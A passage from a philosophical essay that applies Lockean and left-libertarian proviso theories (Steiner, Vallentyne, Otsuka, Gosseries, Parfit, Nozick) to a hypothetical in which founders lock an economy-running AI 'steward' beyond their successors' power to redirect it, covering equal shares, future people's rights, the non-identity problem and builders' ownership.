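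Casal prefers *Conservationist Sufficiency*, on which people who already have enough lose their best excuse for further damage to the environment. Thomas Aquinas held that a man in need may take another person's property to feed himself. Casal thinks need can likewise excuse people from a duty to respect nature, but only while the need lasts. She writes about the environment and other animals, so a parallel argument about the founders would first require showing that they had a duty not to remove their successors' power to decide. If they did, founders living comfortably at 100 could not, on this argument, use need as an excuse for removing that power.

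Her account also helps the successors because she asks for *adequate protection* against deprivation, and she counts insecurity as deprivation, along with poverty and ignorance. If the steward doesn't always work but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of breaking down in each generation, the chance of at least one breakdown within ten generations is nearly one in ten. Successors who can repair or replace it might come through a breakdown, but those who can't might starve. So the decent-share reading might require the founders to leave some capacity to stop or replace the steward, as insurance. They could also insure their successors in other ways, such as leaving full granaries and enough farms that people can run by hand.

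### Three ways to measure an opportunity

Steiner and Vallentyne identify three measures of the opportunities people leave to others, each including everything in the one before it. They don't choose between the measures.

| What the measure counts | What it adds | What it would count in the steward case |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | Land, water, minerals and air, along with things people made and then abandoned | Fields, rivers, forests and ore, and the steward too if it counts as abandoned |
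| All external resources | Everything else that people have made | The steward in any event, along with power stations, hospitals and money |
| All resources | People's own bodies and talents | The successors' health and skills as well |

Under the widest measure, no one has a claim to another person's body. Someone with failing kidneys can claim more external resources, but not somebody else's kidney.

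The measures give different results for gifts. Suppose everyone has a fair share of natural resources and only one person, whom Steiner and Vallentyne call Silver Spoon, starts life with gifts of things other people made. The narrow measure allows this, since the gifts don't change anyone's opportunity to use natural resources. Under the other two, Silver Spoon may keep her gifts only to the extent that others receive as much, unless she compensates them. If the last of the founders, while still alive, gave one family the steward's controls, the narrow measure would allow it, as long as the steward did not count as abandoned.

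Under the widest measure, AI can also reduce opportunity in a new way, by making a talent useless. Someone with a gift for running farms has a valuable talent in the founders' world. Her equally gifted granddaughter cannot put hers to use, because the steward already runs the farms. A living standard of 300 may more than make up for the granddaughter's lost opportunity.

All three measures count opportunities to *use* things. Steiner and Vallentyne don't discuss how much of a field's value lies in deciding what grows there. If much of it does, even the narrow measure could show a loss in the steward case.

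### Dividing 90 units among 30 people

An equal share depends on how many people must share. Suppose nature offers resources worth 90 units and the first generation has ten members. Each may appropriate 9. Fifty years later, while all ten are still alive, another 20 people arrive. Steiner and Vallentyne divide the original value *V* by everyone who has arrived, the *n* earlier people and the *m* later ones:

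V / (n + m) = 90 / (10 + 20) = 3

Each of the original ten must now give up the excess of 6 units or compensate the newcomers for it. The excess totals 60 units, or 3 for each newcomer. The first ten did nothing wrong by holding 9 each, as long as they didn't degrade what they held. Their ownership was always conditional, and the arrival of new people reduced how much each could hold without owing compensation.

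If the generations don't overlap, the shares are the same. The first ten may use up 3 units each and must leave the other 60, or something of equal value, when they die.

Steiner and Vallentyne assign shares to individuals rather than generations. They report that Gosseries tentatively preferred giving each generation an equal share. If there were 90 units of resources, and a generation of 10 people were followed by one of 20, his rule would let the first generation use up 4.5 units each and leave 2.25 for each person in the second. Individual shares seem fairer, since the later people did nothing to deserve half as much.

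Somebody usually chooses to bring newcomers into the world, and this changes who owes them a share. If two people each hold 30 of 60 units and one uses up 20 of his, he can't ask to split the remaining 40 equally. Steiner and Vallentyne argue that he also can't ask the other to contribute if he deliberately has a child. The child is entitled to 30 units, which come out of the parent's share. Other people must provide them only if the parent can't.

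Large families make this difficult. If each of the ten people holding 9 units chose to have two children, each would owe 18 units but hold only 9, and nobody else would have anything to spare. Steiner and Vallentyne discuss only the easiest cases and acknowledge that others may need a more nuanced treatment.

Dividing by 30 also works only because we know the number of people. Casal lists this among the difficulties for equality between generations, since we can't know what an equal share is without knowing how many people will exist. If 300 people eventually share the 90 units, each gets 0.3, and if people never stop arriving, Sanders's problem of tiny shares returns.

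Unlike oil, the power to redirect an AI system isn't used up when people exercise it. If ten founders controlled the steward by majority vote, each would hold a tenth of the votes, and if 20 newcomers joined, each person would hold a thirtieth. Each person's share depends on how many people are alive at the time, not on how many will ever live, so the founders could pass on control forever without running out of it.

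But the 90-unit rule doesn't require them to do so, because a person may keep an excess share if she compensates others for it. The founders could keep every vote and give the newcomers land or money of equal value.

### Oil and a cooling climate

Gosseries also disagrees with them about losses that nobody caused. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only two people who will ever live, and Ann dies before Ben arrives. The world contains 100 units of oil and is getting colder for natural reasons. Both would regard 100 units of oil as exactly enough to compensate Ben for the lost warmth.

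Gosseries would let Ann burn 50 units, because he treats the cold, like the minor ice age, as a loss she didn't cause. Steiner and Vallentyne say she must leave Ben all 100. The warmth gives Ann an advantage worth 100 units of oil. If she burns *x* units, she has 100 + *x* and Ben has 100 − *x*, which are equal only when *x* is zero.

The same method gives less extreme answers in milder climates. If the lost warmth were worth only 40 units of oil, Ann would have 40 + *x* and Ben 100 − *x*, so she could burn 30 and leave him 70.

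Steiner and Vallentyne defend their answer with a case in which people are separated by place instead of time. Two people live on separate islands, and the upstream island has better natural resources. A stream carries 100 fish past both islands, and both people agree that 100 fish would exactly make up for the poorer island. It seems unfair for the person on the better island to take 50 of the fish, even though he did nothing to make the other island poor. Steiner and Vallentyne conclude that people should compare whole bundles of resources, whatever caused the difference.

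According to Steiner and Vallentyne, Gosseries recognises that his Lockean answer is implausible. He is asking what a Lockean can consistently require, while they are asking which version of the proviso is worth holding. Anyone who sees the proviso as a rule against harming people has reason to side with him. The islands example is more persuasive if natural resources belong to everyone equally, which right-libertarians deny.

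People might also lose control over an AI system without anyone choosing it. Suppose the founders leave a steward that people can change, but it grows so complicated that by their grandchildren's time nobody understands how to change it. If nobody could have prevented this, the founders owe nothing for it on Gosseries's view. Under the Egalitarian Proviso, they must still count the loss when working out how much of everything else they may use up. In the original steward case, the founders fixed the aim deliberately, so they are responsible for the effects on both views.

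### Equal opportunity for what?

The Egalitarian Proviso requires opportunities of equal value but leaves open how to value them. In *Libertarianism, Left and Right*, Mazor and Vallentyne (2018) describe one answer from Steiner's earlier work, that a person leaves enough and as good if she takes no more than an equally valuable share of untouched natural resources. They then give a case that poses a problem for this answer. Two people share a single resource, manna. One has an illness, through no fault of his own, and needs two-thirds of the manna to survive, while the other needs one-third. If each takes half, the sick person dies because he is a sixth short, while the healthy person has a sixth to spare.

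Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, avoids this by counting shares as equally advantageous when they let each person reach the same level of welfare. A person may acquire unowned resources if and only if she leaves enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. People who get less welfare from the same resources are therefore entitled to more.

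Otsuka wants to equalise opportunity, not results. Adrian and Bruce start with equal shares and equal abilities. Adrian works and saves while Bruce lies on the beach, and a year later Adrian is much richer. Otsuka would let this inequality stand, since each could have done what the other did. The founders can't defend inequality this way, because their successors never had the choice that the founders made.

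Mazor and Vallentyne report an objection from some theorists on the right, who think fairness means respecting a person's claim to the fruits of her labour. On this view, it would be unfair to allow her fewer natural resources merely because her work is productive. The founders could say that they built the steward and should not owe more for having built it well. That is a better argument for letting them keep what the steward earned them in their lifetimes than for letting them decide what it does after their deaths.

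Arneson's version, as Steiner and Vallentyne quote it, holds that private ownership remains legitimate only if each person in each generation gets the equivalent of a per capita share of "unimproved, undegraded land". They note, following Gosseries, that this leaves out what earlier generations made and abandoned, though they allow that it may not be Arneson's considered view. The first people in the steward example got 5 from raw nature, so founders who had inherited 100 could satisfy Arneson's formula by leaving their successors something worth about 5.

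The philosopher Brian Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, starts from the principle that nobody should be disadvantaged by circumstances she isn't responsible for. People aren't responsible for when they are born, so he concludes that a generation acts unjustly if it leaves a planet that offers fewer opportunities than it enjoyed. He holds people responsible for population size, so population growth doesn't excuse a generation that leaves fewer opportunities per person.

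Barry measures opportunities rather than satisfied preferences because preferences adapt. People who have never seen a forest may not miss one. Under the steward, nine in ten successors now want slower growth and more wild country, but their great-grandchildren may grow up content, without imagining that anyone could choose such a thing. If satisfaction were the measure, their contentment would show that the founders had done no wrong. On Barry's measure it shows very little, because they still lack the opportunity.

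His view gives the successors the best case of any equal-opportunity view, since a rich society that has lost the power to change course could be said to have "fewer opportunities". But the opportunity he wants to preserve is the capacity to lead a good life, and the founders could reply that people can lead good lives under a steward they can't redirect.

### Equal value without equal control

Steiner, Vallentyne and Otsuka all let more of one resource make up for less of another, as Ben's oil makes up for his cold weather. For Steiner and Vallentyne, someone who uses less than her share of water may use more than her share of oil, and improved land or factories can partly make up for depleted oil.

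Otsuka imagines an island where the disabled inhabitants own all the beachfront and the able-bodied own all the farmland. The able-bodied trade food for access to the beach, and the two groups may end up with the same opportunity for welfare. Neither group controls what the other owns. The arrangement is attractive partly because each group has something the other wants, so both can bargain. The steward's successors can't bargain with it this way, because it gives them food whether or not they offer anything in return, and nothing they offer will change its aim.

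In 2009 Steiner and Vallentyne openly speculated that future people would on average have opportunities at least as good as those of people alive then. They expected knowledge, technology and valuable abandoned resources to make up for the depletion of oil and the warming of the climate. Most inventions are worth inheriting partly because they can be used for purposes their makers never thought of. The steward is worth less in this respect because it will only ever serve one purpose, but under the proviso everything it produces still counts in the founders' favour.

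Otsuka mentions a less demanding egalitarian test that could reveal the loss of control. On this test, shares are equal if nobody would prefer to trade her bundle for anyone else's. If a successor would trade 300 and no say over the steward for the founders' 100 and the power to decide what to build, her share is not equal to theirs, even though she is three times as rich. Some of the nine in ten who want more wild country might well make that trade. Contented great-grandchildren probably would not, so the test has the weakness that Barry found in measuring satisfaction.

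The founders could also pass the test by giving successors more. If the steward produced 1,000 instead of 300, fewer successors would want to swap, and at some level of wealth perhaps none would. The successors' shares would then count as equal, even though they would have no more control over the steward than before.

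## Whether people not yet born can hold a claim under the proviso

Every verdict on the founders so far depends on the assumption that their successors can have a claim against them. But the founders finished building the steward and died before any successor existed, and some philosophers deny that anybody can owe anything to people who don't exist yet. The proviso is a rule about what people owe each other, so if the successors had no claim, the founders might still have acted badly, but only by breaking what Steiner and Vallentyne call an impersonal duty, one owed to nobody.

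### Choices and interests

On the *choice theory* of rights, also known as the will theory, a right protects its holder's ability to choose. If a woman has a right against her neighbour, she can insist that he do his duty or release him from it. Plants and young children can't have rights on this theory. Neither can people who don't exist yet, because they can't insist on a duty or release anyone from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, Hillel Steiner is among the philosophers who accept this conclusion. He and Vallentyne assume only for the sake of argument that future people have rights.

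Libertarians have nearly always held the choice theory of rights. Right-libertarians have usually denied that future people have rights but allowed that the dead keep some, above all the right to leave property by will. Someone with both views could respect the founders' wishes for the steward after their deaths while giving the successors no claim against them. Steiner and Vallentyne think that dead people have no rights.

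On the *interest theory*, a right protects its holder's interests. Children and many animals can then have rights, and so can future people, because what we do now can affect the interests they will have. Libertarians have avoided this theory because it could justify forcing competent adults to do what is good for them, such as quitting smoking.

Vallentyne's *choice-prioritizing theory* combines the two and puts choices first. If a woman has a right that a man not do something, either of these is enough to make his doing it wrong:

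1. She has validly refused, meaning that she has freely and knowingly objected.
2. She has not validly consented, and what he does is against her interests.

Forcing help on a smoker who has refused it therefore violates the smoker's rights. But someone who pushes a woman out of the path of a truck she hasn't seen doesn't violate her rights, because she has neither consented nor refused and the push is good for her. Future people have made no choices about what we do now, so only the second condition can protect them, as the interest theory would.

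This makes it harder to object to the steward on behalf of the founders' successors. Nine in ten successors want the steward to behave differently, but none of them existed to refuse when the founders acted. Their complaint therefore has to be that losing control was against their interests. It probably was, since adults generally have an interest in deciding how their own society runs, but anyone who thinks only living standards matter will disagree.

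### The delayed bomb

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a man who hides a bomb in a kindergarten closet and sets it to explode in six years. It kills or maims five-year-olds who had not been conceived when he set the timer. Wolf adds in *Intergenerational Justice* that the man might die right after planting the bomb, so that his life never overlaps with theirs. The choice theory arguably implies that he violated nobody's rights, because the children had no rights when he acted. Steiner and Vallentyne admit that this is counterintuitive but leave the dispute open.

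People who think the bomber violated the children's rights needn't claim that the children had rights six years earlier. They can say that the children have a right not to be killed when the bomb goes off, and that the man's earlier act violates it. Davidson (2008), in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, accepts this and notes that the law already deals with some harms done before conception, such as those caused by drug manufacturers' malpractice. The children could not have pressed their claim while the bomber was alive, but Wolf points out that people can have a right they are unable to enforce.

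It also doesn't matter that the bomber couldn't have named his victims, because a right to stay alive or to have enough to eat belongs to whoever comes to exist. Such a right doesn't imply a right to come into existence, so a couple who decide against having children wrong no one.

The bomb example involves bodily injury, but the proviso is about resources. The libertarian Jan Narveson argued that we can't damage future people's property, because they own nothing now and whatever we destroy won't be there for them to own. Similarly, people may deplore great-grandparents who squandered the family fortune, but they would struggle to show that this violated their rights. Davidson replies that the atmosphere differs from a family fortune because nobody owns it, so nobody is entitled to pass on an altered one that will damage what later people make by their own work. His reply covers things that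 nobody made, and it is less clear how far it helps people who inherit a machine.

### When generations overlap

Overlap between generations partly rescues the choice theory. Some older people are still alive and acting when younger people become able to choose, so they can owe the younger people duties. The older people's holdings then shrink as newcomers arrive, as in the example of the 90 units.

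This helps less with control over AI than with land. Suppose, changing the steward case slightly, that the founders lock the steward in year 0, the first successors reach adulthood in year 30, and the last founder dies in year 60. If the founders still have a key in year 30, the successors can demand a share in it. If the founders destroyed the key in year 1, there is nothing to share, and on the choice theory they did not violate the successors' rights, because the successors had none in year 1. At most, the successors can claim compensation from whatever the founders still own. So on this theory the founders do better by destroying the key early, which seems backwards to me.

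Overlap also lets generations bargain. Steiner and Vallentyne use climate change as an example. To put numbers on their example, suppose that limiting warming would cost the old 10 units and bring them only 4, but would bring the young 9. The old have no reason to act alone. If the young pay them 7, the old gain 1 overall and the young gain 2. People born a century later also benefit, although nobody bargained on their behalf. Similarly, young adults could pay the builders of an AI system to keep it changeable, provided they grew up before the builders locked it.

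### Who would have existed anyway

Even if future people can have rights, there is a further difficulty, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so almost anything that changes when people conceive, or with whom, changes who comes to exist. Parfit asks how many of us could say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. Student exchanges can have the same effect. The European Commission estimated that the Erasmus programme, which has had more than 15 million participants since 1987, may have led to over a million babies, most of whom would very probably not have existed otherwise.

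Parfit imagines a policy that slightly raises the quality of life for about three generations, then lowers it for the fourth and much more for several after that. Choosing this policy seems wrong. But within a few generations, no one alive would have existed under the alternative, so the policy has made none of them worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the difficulty to three conflicting intuitions: that a wrong act must be bad for someone, that giving someone a flawed but worthwhile life she could not otherwise have had isn't bad for her, and that such acts are nevertheless wrong.

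An AI system that runs a whole economy would change who is born far more than railways or Erasmus did, because it would affect where people live, what work they do and whom they meet. Applied to the proviso, with a successor called Clara, the argument runs like this:

1. On a no-worse-off reading that compares one person in two histories, the founders wrong Clara only if she is worse off than she would have been without the steward.
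2. Without the steward, other people would have met and had other children, and Clara would never have existed.
3. So there is no living standard that Clara would have had without the steward, and nothing with which to compare hers.
4. The founders therefore haven't made her worse off, and the same is true of every other successor whose existence depended on the steward.

The conclusion holds whether Clara has 300, 70 or 15. It also undermines the earlier suggestion that the successors are more *subjected* than they would have been without the steward, since most of them would not have existed.

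Defenders of this reading could compare generations instead of individuals. Gosseries's inheritance baseline is easy to restate this way: the founders must leave at least 100 to whoever comes next, so Clara can claim her part of it even if she wouldn't have existed without the steward. But the restated rule needs a new defence. Nozick could tell latecomers that they had no complaint because property hadn't made them worse off. The restated rule instead gives latecomers a share, and its defenders have to explain why people are entitled to it.

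The original reading still works for people who already exist. If the last living founder could unlock the steward and refuses, he leaves Clara worse off than she could have been, and his refusal did nothing to bring her into existence. The philosopher George Sher similarly argues that people who fail to repair a historical injustice can commit a new wrong against the victims' descendants, even if those descendants exist only because of the original injustice. This doesn't help in the original steward case, because the founders are dead and nobody has a key.

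### Claims to a share

Readings that give each person a share do better, because they compare what Clara has with what she is due. If Clara gets less than an equally advantageous share, the founders have broken Otsuka's rule, whether or not she would have existed if they had kept it.

Steiner and Vallentyne's provisos first need a small change. Their egalitarian version forbids a use of resources only if it "adversely affects" someone left with less than an equal opportunity. If this means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, the founders haven't adversely affected Clara, and they satisfy the proviso however little they leave her. The decent-share version also contains the phrase "adversely affects". Steiner and Vallentyne say that they do not address the non-identity problem.

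One repair is to ask whether the founders left too little for whoever came next by using more than their own share. This still protects people from blame for shortages they did nothing to cause, which was the useful part of the original clause. The earlier verdicts do not change. Leaving Clara 70 violates the proviso only on the equal-opportunity reading, while leaving her 15 violates it on both readings.

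A harder objection applies to the repaired versions too. The philosopher James Woodward argued that an act can wrong someone without making him worse off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saves Smith's life, but the airline still wrongs him. Davidson replies that the airline could have respected Smith's right by selling him the ticket. But if the founders had left equal shares by not building the steward, Clara would not have existed to receive one. Davidson finds it hard to see how anyone could violate a right that was logically impossible to respect.

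I think the answer depends on whether we accept Davidson's principle. Those who do must conclude that Clara has no claim to a share that she could have had only in a world without her. Those who reject it can say that a person may have a complaint about how others brought her into the world without wishing that they hadn't. But the principle doesn't rule out every complaint against the founders. They could have built the steward and also set aside more for whoever was alive a century later, for instance by sealing a fund or a second key. If that would hardly have changed who was born before the seal broke, they could have respected Clara's claim. Parfit's argument is strong against complaints that the founders built the steward at all, but weaker against complaints about particular things they failed to leave with it.

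### Harm below a threshold

The other main response is to change what counts as harm. Meyer and Roser, in *Enough for the Future*, argue that an action harms a person if it causes her life to fall below a level that people are entitled to. They also keep the ordinary notion of harm, so an action that meets either one counts as harmful.

| Notion of harm | What Clara's life is compared with | Whether it can cover Clara |
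|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Her life before the act | No, because she didn't exist then |
| With and without | Her life if the founders had done nothing that affected her | No, because she wouldn't have existed |
| Threshold | The level people ought to have | Yes, if she is below it |
| Combined | Her life without the act, or the threshold | Yes, but only by way of the threshold |

Critics say that the threshold notion on its own misses obvious harms. If someone steals a rich man's convertible, the owner stays far above any plausible threshold, but the thief has surely harmed him. The combined view counts this as harm because the owner would have existed anyway. But Clara can appeal only to the threshold. If it is 20, the founders don't harm her by leaving her 70 instead of 100, even though they have taken much more from her than a car.

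The combined view also treats people differently depending on when their parents conceived them. A child already born when the founders acted, who ends up with 70 instead of 100, can say that the founders harmed her, but Clara can't, though she also has 70. Parfit thought this kind of difference shouldn't matter. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same handicap in equally many children, one by treating babies in the womb and the other by advising women to delay conception. If there were money for only one, he saw no reason to prefer either. On the combined view, cancelling the first looks worse, since only the children denied treatment in the womb would have been better off if their programme had gone ahead.

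Meyer and Roser accept a similar result in a case about parents. A woman has an illness that will give any child she conceives now a slight handicap, and a three-month treatment would prevent this. The child would still have a life well above the threshold, so they conclude that she doesn't owe it to this child to wait. She may have other reasons to wait, such as her own interests or other people's. Anyone who thinks she would wrong the child by not waiting will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

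Another objection is that a person with a worthwhile life would waive any right that, if respected, would have prevented her existence, so even a real harm to her would not be a wrong. The reply is that being glad to exist doesn't cancel every complaint, which raises the disagreement with Davidson again.

Much then depends on where the threshold lies. It could be very low, at a life not worth living. Williams and Harris (2014) argue in *What is the harm in harmful conception?* that the interests of those we might create give us good reasons not to create people with such lives. No successor in the steward case is near this threshold. It could instead be set at the founders' own living standard of 100, which would make 70 a harm. Meyer and Roser think such comparisons can help to set the threshold but can't be its only basis. If they were, a destitute generation could satisfy the rule by leaving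 everyone after it destitute too.

The threshold needn't be a living standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intergenerational justice reads Rawls's duty to save for just institutions as setting a threshold of another kind. Someone who thought that people can't have just institutions unless they can change how the economy is run could say that the successors fall below the threshold at 300. But that would be a claim about justice, which doesn't follow from the threshold notion of harm.

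Davidson believes that nobody has solved the non-identity problem. He recommends that governments treat climate damage as a wrong to future people until theory and intuition agree, because rules about risk already protect everyone else and the question is whether to exclude one group from them. That policy is reasonable under uncertainty, and it would cover a steward likely to ruin later people's farms. It is less help to successors who are rich and healthy but can't redirect the system, because no established rule protects contemporaries from that loss, so governments have none to extend.

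### A finite stock and a power held in turn

If future people do have claims to a share, there may be very many claimants. The per-person shares that Steiner and Vallentyne calculate depend on their assumption that the number of generations is finite. Without that assumption, Sanders's problem of tiny shares returns.

If each generation used only 1 per cent of what remained of a finite stock, the stock would never run out completely. Starting from 1,000 units, the first generation would use 10 units and the hundredth about 3.7. If each generation had ten people who together needed at least 5 units to live decently, the seventieth would be the first to fall short. So the decent-share reading also faces a problem, only later.

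Davidson finds the same difficulty with the atmosphere. Any emission of greenhouse gases leaves later people with some risk of damage, so a strict proviso would ban fossil fuels entirely, and he concludes that the proviso doesn't help in analysing climate damage. He seems to reject it too quickly, since Steiner and Vallentyne let people make up for what they use with other things of value. But people would have to keep providing these substitutes because, as Wolf notes, those who keep using resources faster than they replace them or find substitutes will eventually leave nothing.

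The power to redirect an AI system isn't used up like this. If one generation changes a system's aim and the next changes it back, the third can still change it again. Land is similar. Farming hadn't used up the island's plots, and the eleventh generation found none available because earlier families had kept them for their heirs.

So the founders can't defend the lock by arguing that, with so many people to come, any share of control would be too small to matter. Steiner and Vallentyne don't discuss control that each generation holds in turn, and applying their argument here shows only that control can be handed on through any number of generations. It gives no reason why a person's share has to include control.

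A generation can use up the power only by locking the system. If the tenth generation does this, the eleventh inherits no power to exercise. For every generation to have its turn, none can have the right to make its choice final. Each would hold the system much as a tenant for life holds a house. This is less than the full ownership that Steiner and Vallentyne describe, since a full owner may destroy what she owns. The founders would lose the right to lock the system, but so would every later generation.

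A generation can inherit control of the steward without inheriting every option that earlier generations had. If the third generation has the steward drain a wetland, the fourth can tell it to stop draining wetlands, but may not be able to restore that one. Someone also has to train people who understand the system well enough to change it, and a generation that does too little of this may leave the next with a formal power it can't use.

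## Whether the proviso covers machines that someone built

Locke's farmers enclosed land that nobody had made. The founders built the steward, and they could say that this puts it outside the proviso altogether, so that no generation has to hold it as a tenant for life. Their argument has four steps:

1. The proviso limits what people may do with things that nobody made.
2. The founders made the steward.
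3. So the proviso doesn't limit what they may do with it, and they owe their successors no share in it.
4. People with no claim to a share in a thing have no claim to a say over it.

### Labour and invention

Locke's *Second Treatise* supports the argument well. Someone who meddles with his neighbour's plot when equally good land is left for him to improve wants "the benefit of another's Pains", to which he has no right (§34). Locke also credits labour with nine-tenths of the value of useful things, then raises the figure to ninety-nine hundredths for most of them (§40). He says an English acre that bears twenty bushels of wheat benefits mankind by £5 a year, while an equally good acre in America may not be worth a penny (§43). A pound was 240 pence, so by that estimate nature contributes less than 1/1,200 of the English acre's value.

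The steward adds 200 to the successors' living standard. On Locke's higher figure for labour's share, 198 of that comes from labour and 2 from nature. On his lower figure, 20 comes from nature. The founders could therefore argue that they gave their successors 200 when they owed them at most 20.

Locke gets his figures by comparing worked land with unworked land and crediting labour with the whole difference. But a ploughman without soil grows nothing, so by the same method the soil is responsible for the entire crop. The method can't divide a crop between labour and soil when the crop needs both. Shrader-Frechette argues that because land doesn't get all its value from labour, some control over property in land rests with the community. That would give the successors more than a payment, though it is hard to see how much control a hundredth of the value could justify.

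Nozick has a defence of the builder that doesn't depend on these proportions. He imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher hasn't worsened the situation of sick people who need the drug, because they can get the same chemicals. Somebody else could buy his whole supply of the drug without breaking the proviso. Nozick compares the researcher to the only surgeon able to perform some operation, who eats ordinary food to stay alive. Her meals don't violate the proviso because they don't make food scarce. The founders can say that they made their machine from sand, copper, electricity and a great deal of text, and that anybody else could have done the same.

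Nozick then adds two qualifications. Suppose someone finds a natural substance in a remote place, discovers that it cures a disease and takes all of it. At first he deprives nobody, since nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that others would have, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the finder's right, for instance his power to bequeath the substance. Similarly, Nozick thinks that people who independently invent the same thing should be free to use and sell it. Because news of an invention stops most people from trying to reinvent it, he proposes that patents last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken.

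If other engineers would have built something like the steward 20 years after the founders did, then by Nozick's rule of thumb a patent on the design should last about 20 years. Successors who arrive after that should be free to build their own, but in the steward case they can't replace the one they have. Nozick's researcher keeps his drug without stopping anyone from making another, so Nozick's defence of him covers founders who keep the steward to themselves but not founders who make it the only one. Nozick ties the limit on the finder to his very low baseline, so it may not help people with a living standard of 300. He doesn't attach this condition to the freedom of independent inventors.

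### Whether the materials are still there

The researcher's defence also depends on the chemicals staying easy to get, and the materials for AI may not stay that way. More and more of the text on the internet comes from AI systems, and successive systems trained on such text can produce worse and worse output. According to *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, developers could come to need collections gathered before generative AI spread in 2022, which would give companies that already hold them an advantage over newcomers. If so, the early builders used a common material and left it in worse condition for those who came later. The complaint is weaker if developers find cheap ways to filter out machine-made text.

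Computing power raises a similar problem. Frazier mostly wants to protect AI from government interference, but he allows that individual firms' growing control of scarce computing power could become a Lockean concern. Locke's limit on waste doesn't obviously help, because nobody expects these firms to leave their machines idle. Frazier thinks it matters more whether other researchers have the means to do basic work, which is close to asking whether the firms have left enough and as good.

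### What a machine contains

Hillel Steiner argues that a title to a made thing is only as good as the titles to whatever it was made from, just as Elizabeth's title to the English throne depends on William the Conqueror's. "Nothing gets made from nothing," he writes (*Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, 2009), and everything made comes ultimately from natural resources. If the founders burned more than their share of the world's gas to train the steward, their title to the steward is flawed too.

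He proposes that once everything in nature has an owner, the owners must pay its value into a fund, ultimately a global one, in which everyone has a right to an equal share. A revised version of the essay, *Left-Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* on the site Bleeding Heart Libertarians, explains that owners owe this for taking a freedom from everyone else, unless equivalent resources remain open. Dennis (2014), in *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources*, similarly holds that later generations are entitled to natural resources equal to ours, and that people who destroy or degrade these resources must leave later people other goods that are equally useful for living well. Founders who leave 300 have probably compensated later people for the gas and copper.

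One of Steiner's examples suggests a different remedy. If people own whatever they make, parents would own their children for life. Steiner avoids this conclusion by pointing out that making a child also takes genetic information, which no person made. The rule for natural resources can therefore restrict parents' rights, and he suggests that it can end them when the child grows up. If a natural ingredient can put a time limit on a maker's rights, the founders' rights over the steward might expire too. The comparison isn't close, because a child grows into someone who owns herself, but it shows that a maker's rights needn't be permanent.

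In the Liberty Fund exchange, Peter Vallentyne denies that self-ownership gives a person title to whatever she works on. A trespasser who plants tomatoes on someone else's land loses his labour and owns neither the land nor the tomatoes. Vallentyne thinks people can lose labour to a commons in the same way. They can still acquire unowned things by staking a claim when the proviso holds, but he treats this as a separate moral power that doesn't follow from self-ownership. So on his view, building a machine gives the founders ownership of it only if they first satisfy the proviso for what went into it.

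Text is the most awkward ingredient, because companies train AI systems on the writing of a great many people, including some who died long ago. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, reports the usual defence, that models contain statistical patterns and not copies of their training data, and that human artists also learn from other people's work. He replies that an AI model, unlike a human artist, can't answer for how it uses that work. This dispute is about creators' rights, whereas the proviso is about what remains for everyone else. On that question, Locke's example of a man who drinks from a river and leaves plenty for others favours the builders, since a company that trains a model on Shakespeare leaves the plays as available as before.

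Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares the scientific literature to the common fields of preindustrial England and argues that AI makes it possible to enclose the literature for the first time. In this account, companies turn the shared resource into private wealth without having to restrict access to any paper, while "slop spam" undermines the social systems that support it. If Williams is right, later people have a complaint about damage to a commons, whether or not anybody claims to own it.

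Locke gives the best reason to doubt that the steward is the founders' work alone. He traces a loaf of bread back past the ploughman, reaper, thresher and baker to the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough (§43). The steward could be traced back in the same way, through chip factories, power stations and libraries. Labour would still account for nearly all its value, but other people would have done much of that labour, including engineers the founders could have paid and authors who died before the founders could pay them.

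### Discoveries that change everyone's share

Knowledge, which is usually the result of somebody's labour, complicates the proviso. A mountain was no use as a source of iron until people knew about iron. Helga Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, infers that each discovery changes what counts as a natural resource, and so what people must leave for others. Old shipping records and forum posts likewise became a resource for training machines only when engineers learned how to use them.

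Varden thinks this creates a serious problem for Lockeans. If everyone's fair share has to follow the latest science, a scientist must give away knowledge that she worked for. A geologist who finds oil under some farms can put the farmers' titles in doubt, and may decide not to look under her friends' land. Varden tries to solve the problem and concludes that she can't. The founders could use her argument to defend keeping their methods secret.

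However, she also says that if people depend on a system to get their fair share, those in charge of it can't withhold their knowledge of it. She is discussing the systems on which other Lockean theories rely, such as a market economy, but the successors likewise depend on the steward for their food. By her rule, the founders must at least tell the successors how the steward works, though that knowledge might not be enough to let them change it.

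Wolf claims that future people's basic needs can limit present property rights, and someone who agrees can apply that limit even to owners who worked for what they own. Suppose a prospector spends ten years finding an oilfield and builds the wells herself. Restricting her seems harsher than restricting someone who merely owned the ground above the oil, since without her later people might never have had it. But although her work earns her a reward, it doesn't explain why she may leave later people unable to feed themselves, so Wolf's supporter can pay her generously and keep the restriction. However, if labour never cancels the restriction, it applies to seeds, tractors and AI systems as well as oil, and owners of almost anything productive might have to consider the needs of people centuries away.

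### When the makers die

On one libertarian view, the steward's status changes because all the founders are dead when the successors arrive. Steiner and Vallentyne give everyone an equal claim to natural resources, which they take to include abandoned artifacts, such as the estate of a monk who has given up all his possessions.

They also deny that anybody has a right to make a bequest, in the strict sense of a gift from a dead person, because dead people have no rights. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that the choice theory and the interest theory of rights tend to agree on this, because the dead can't choose and, on his account, can't benefit or suffer setbacks. So whatever people still own when they die joins the common pool. If the founders died owning the steward, it is now in the pool with the fields and rivers, along with the writing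 of any dead author who didn't give it away while alive.

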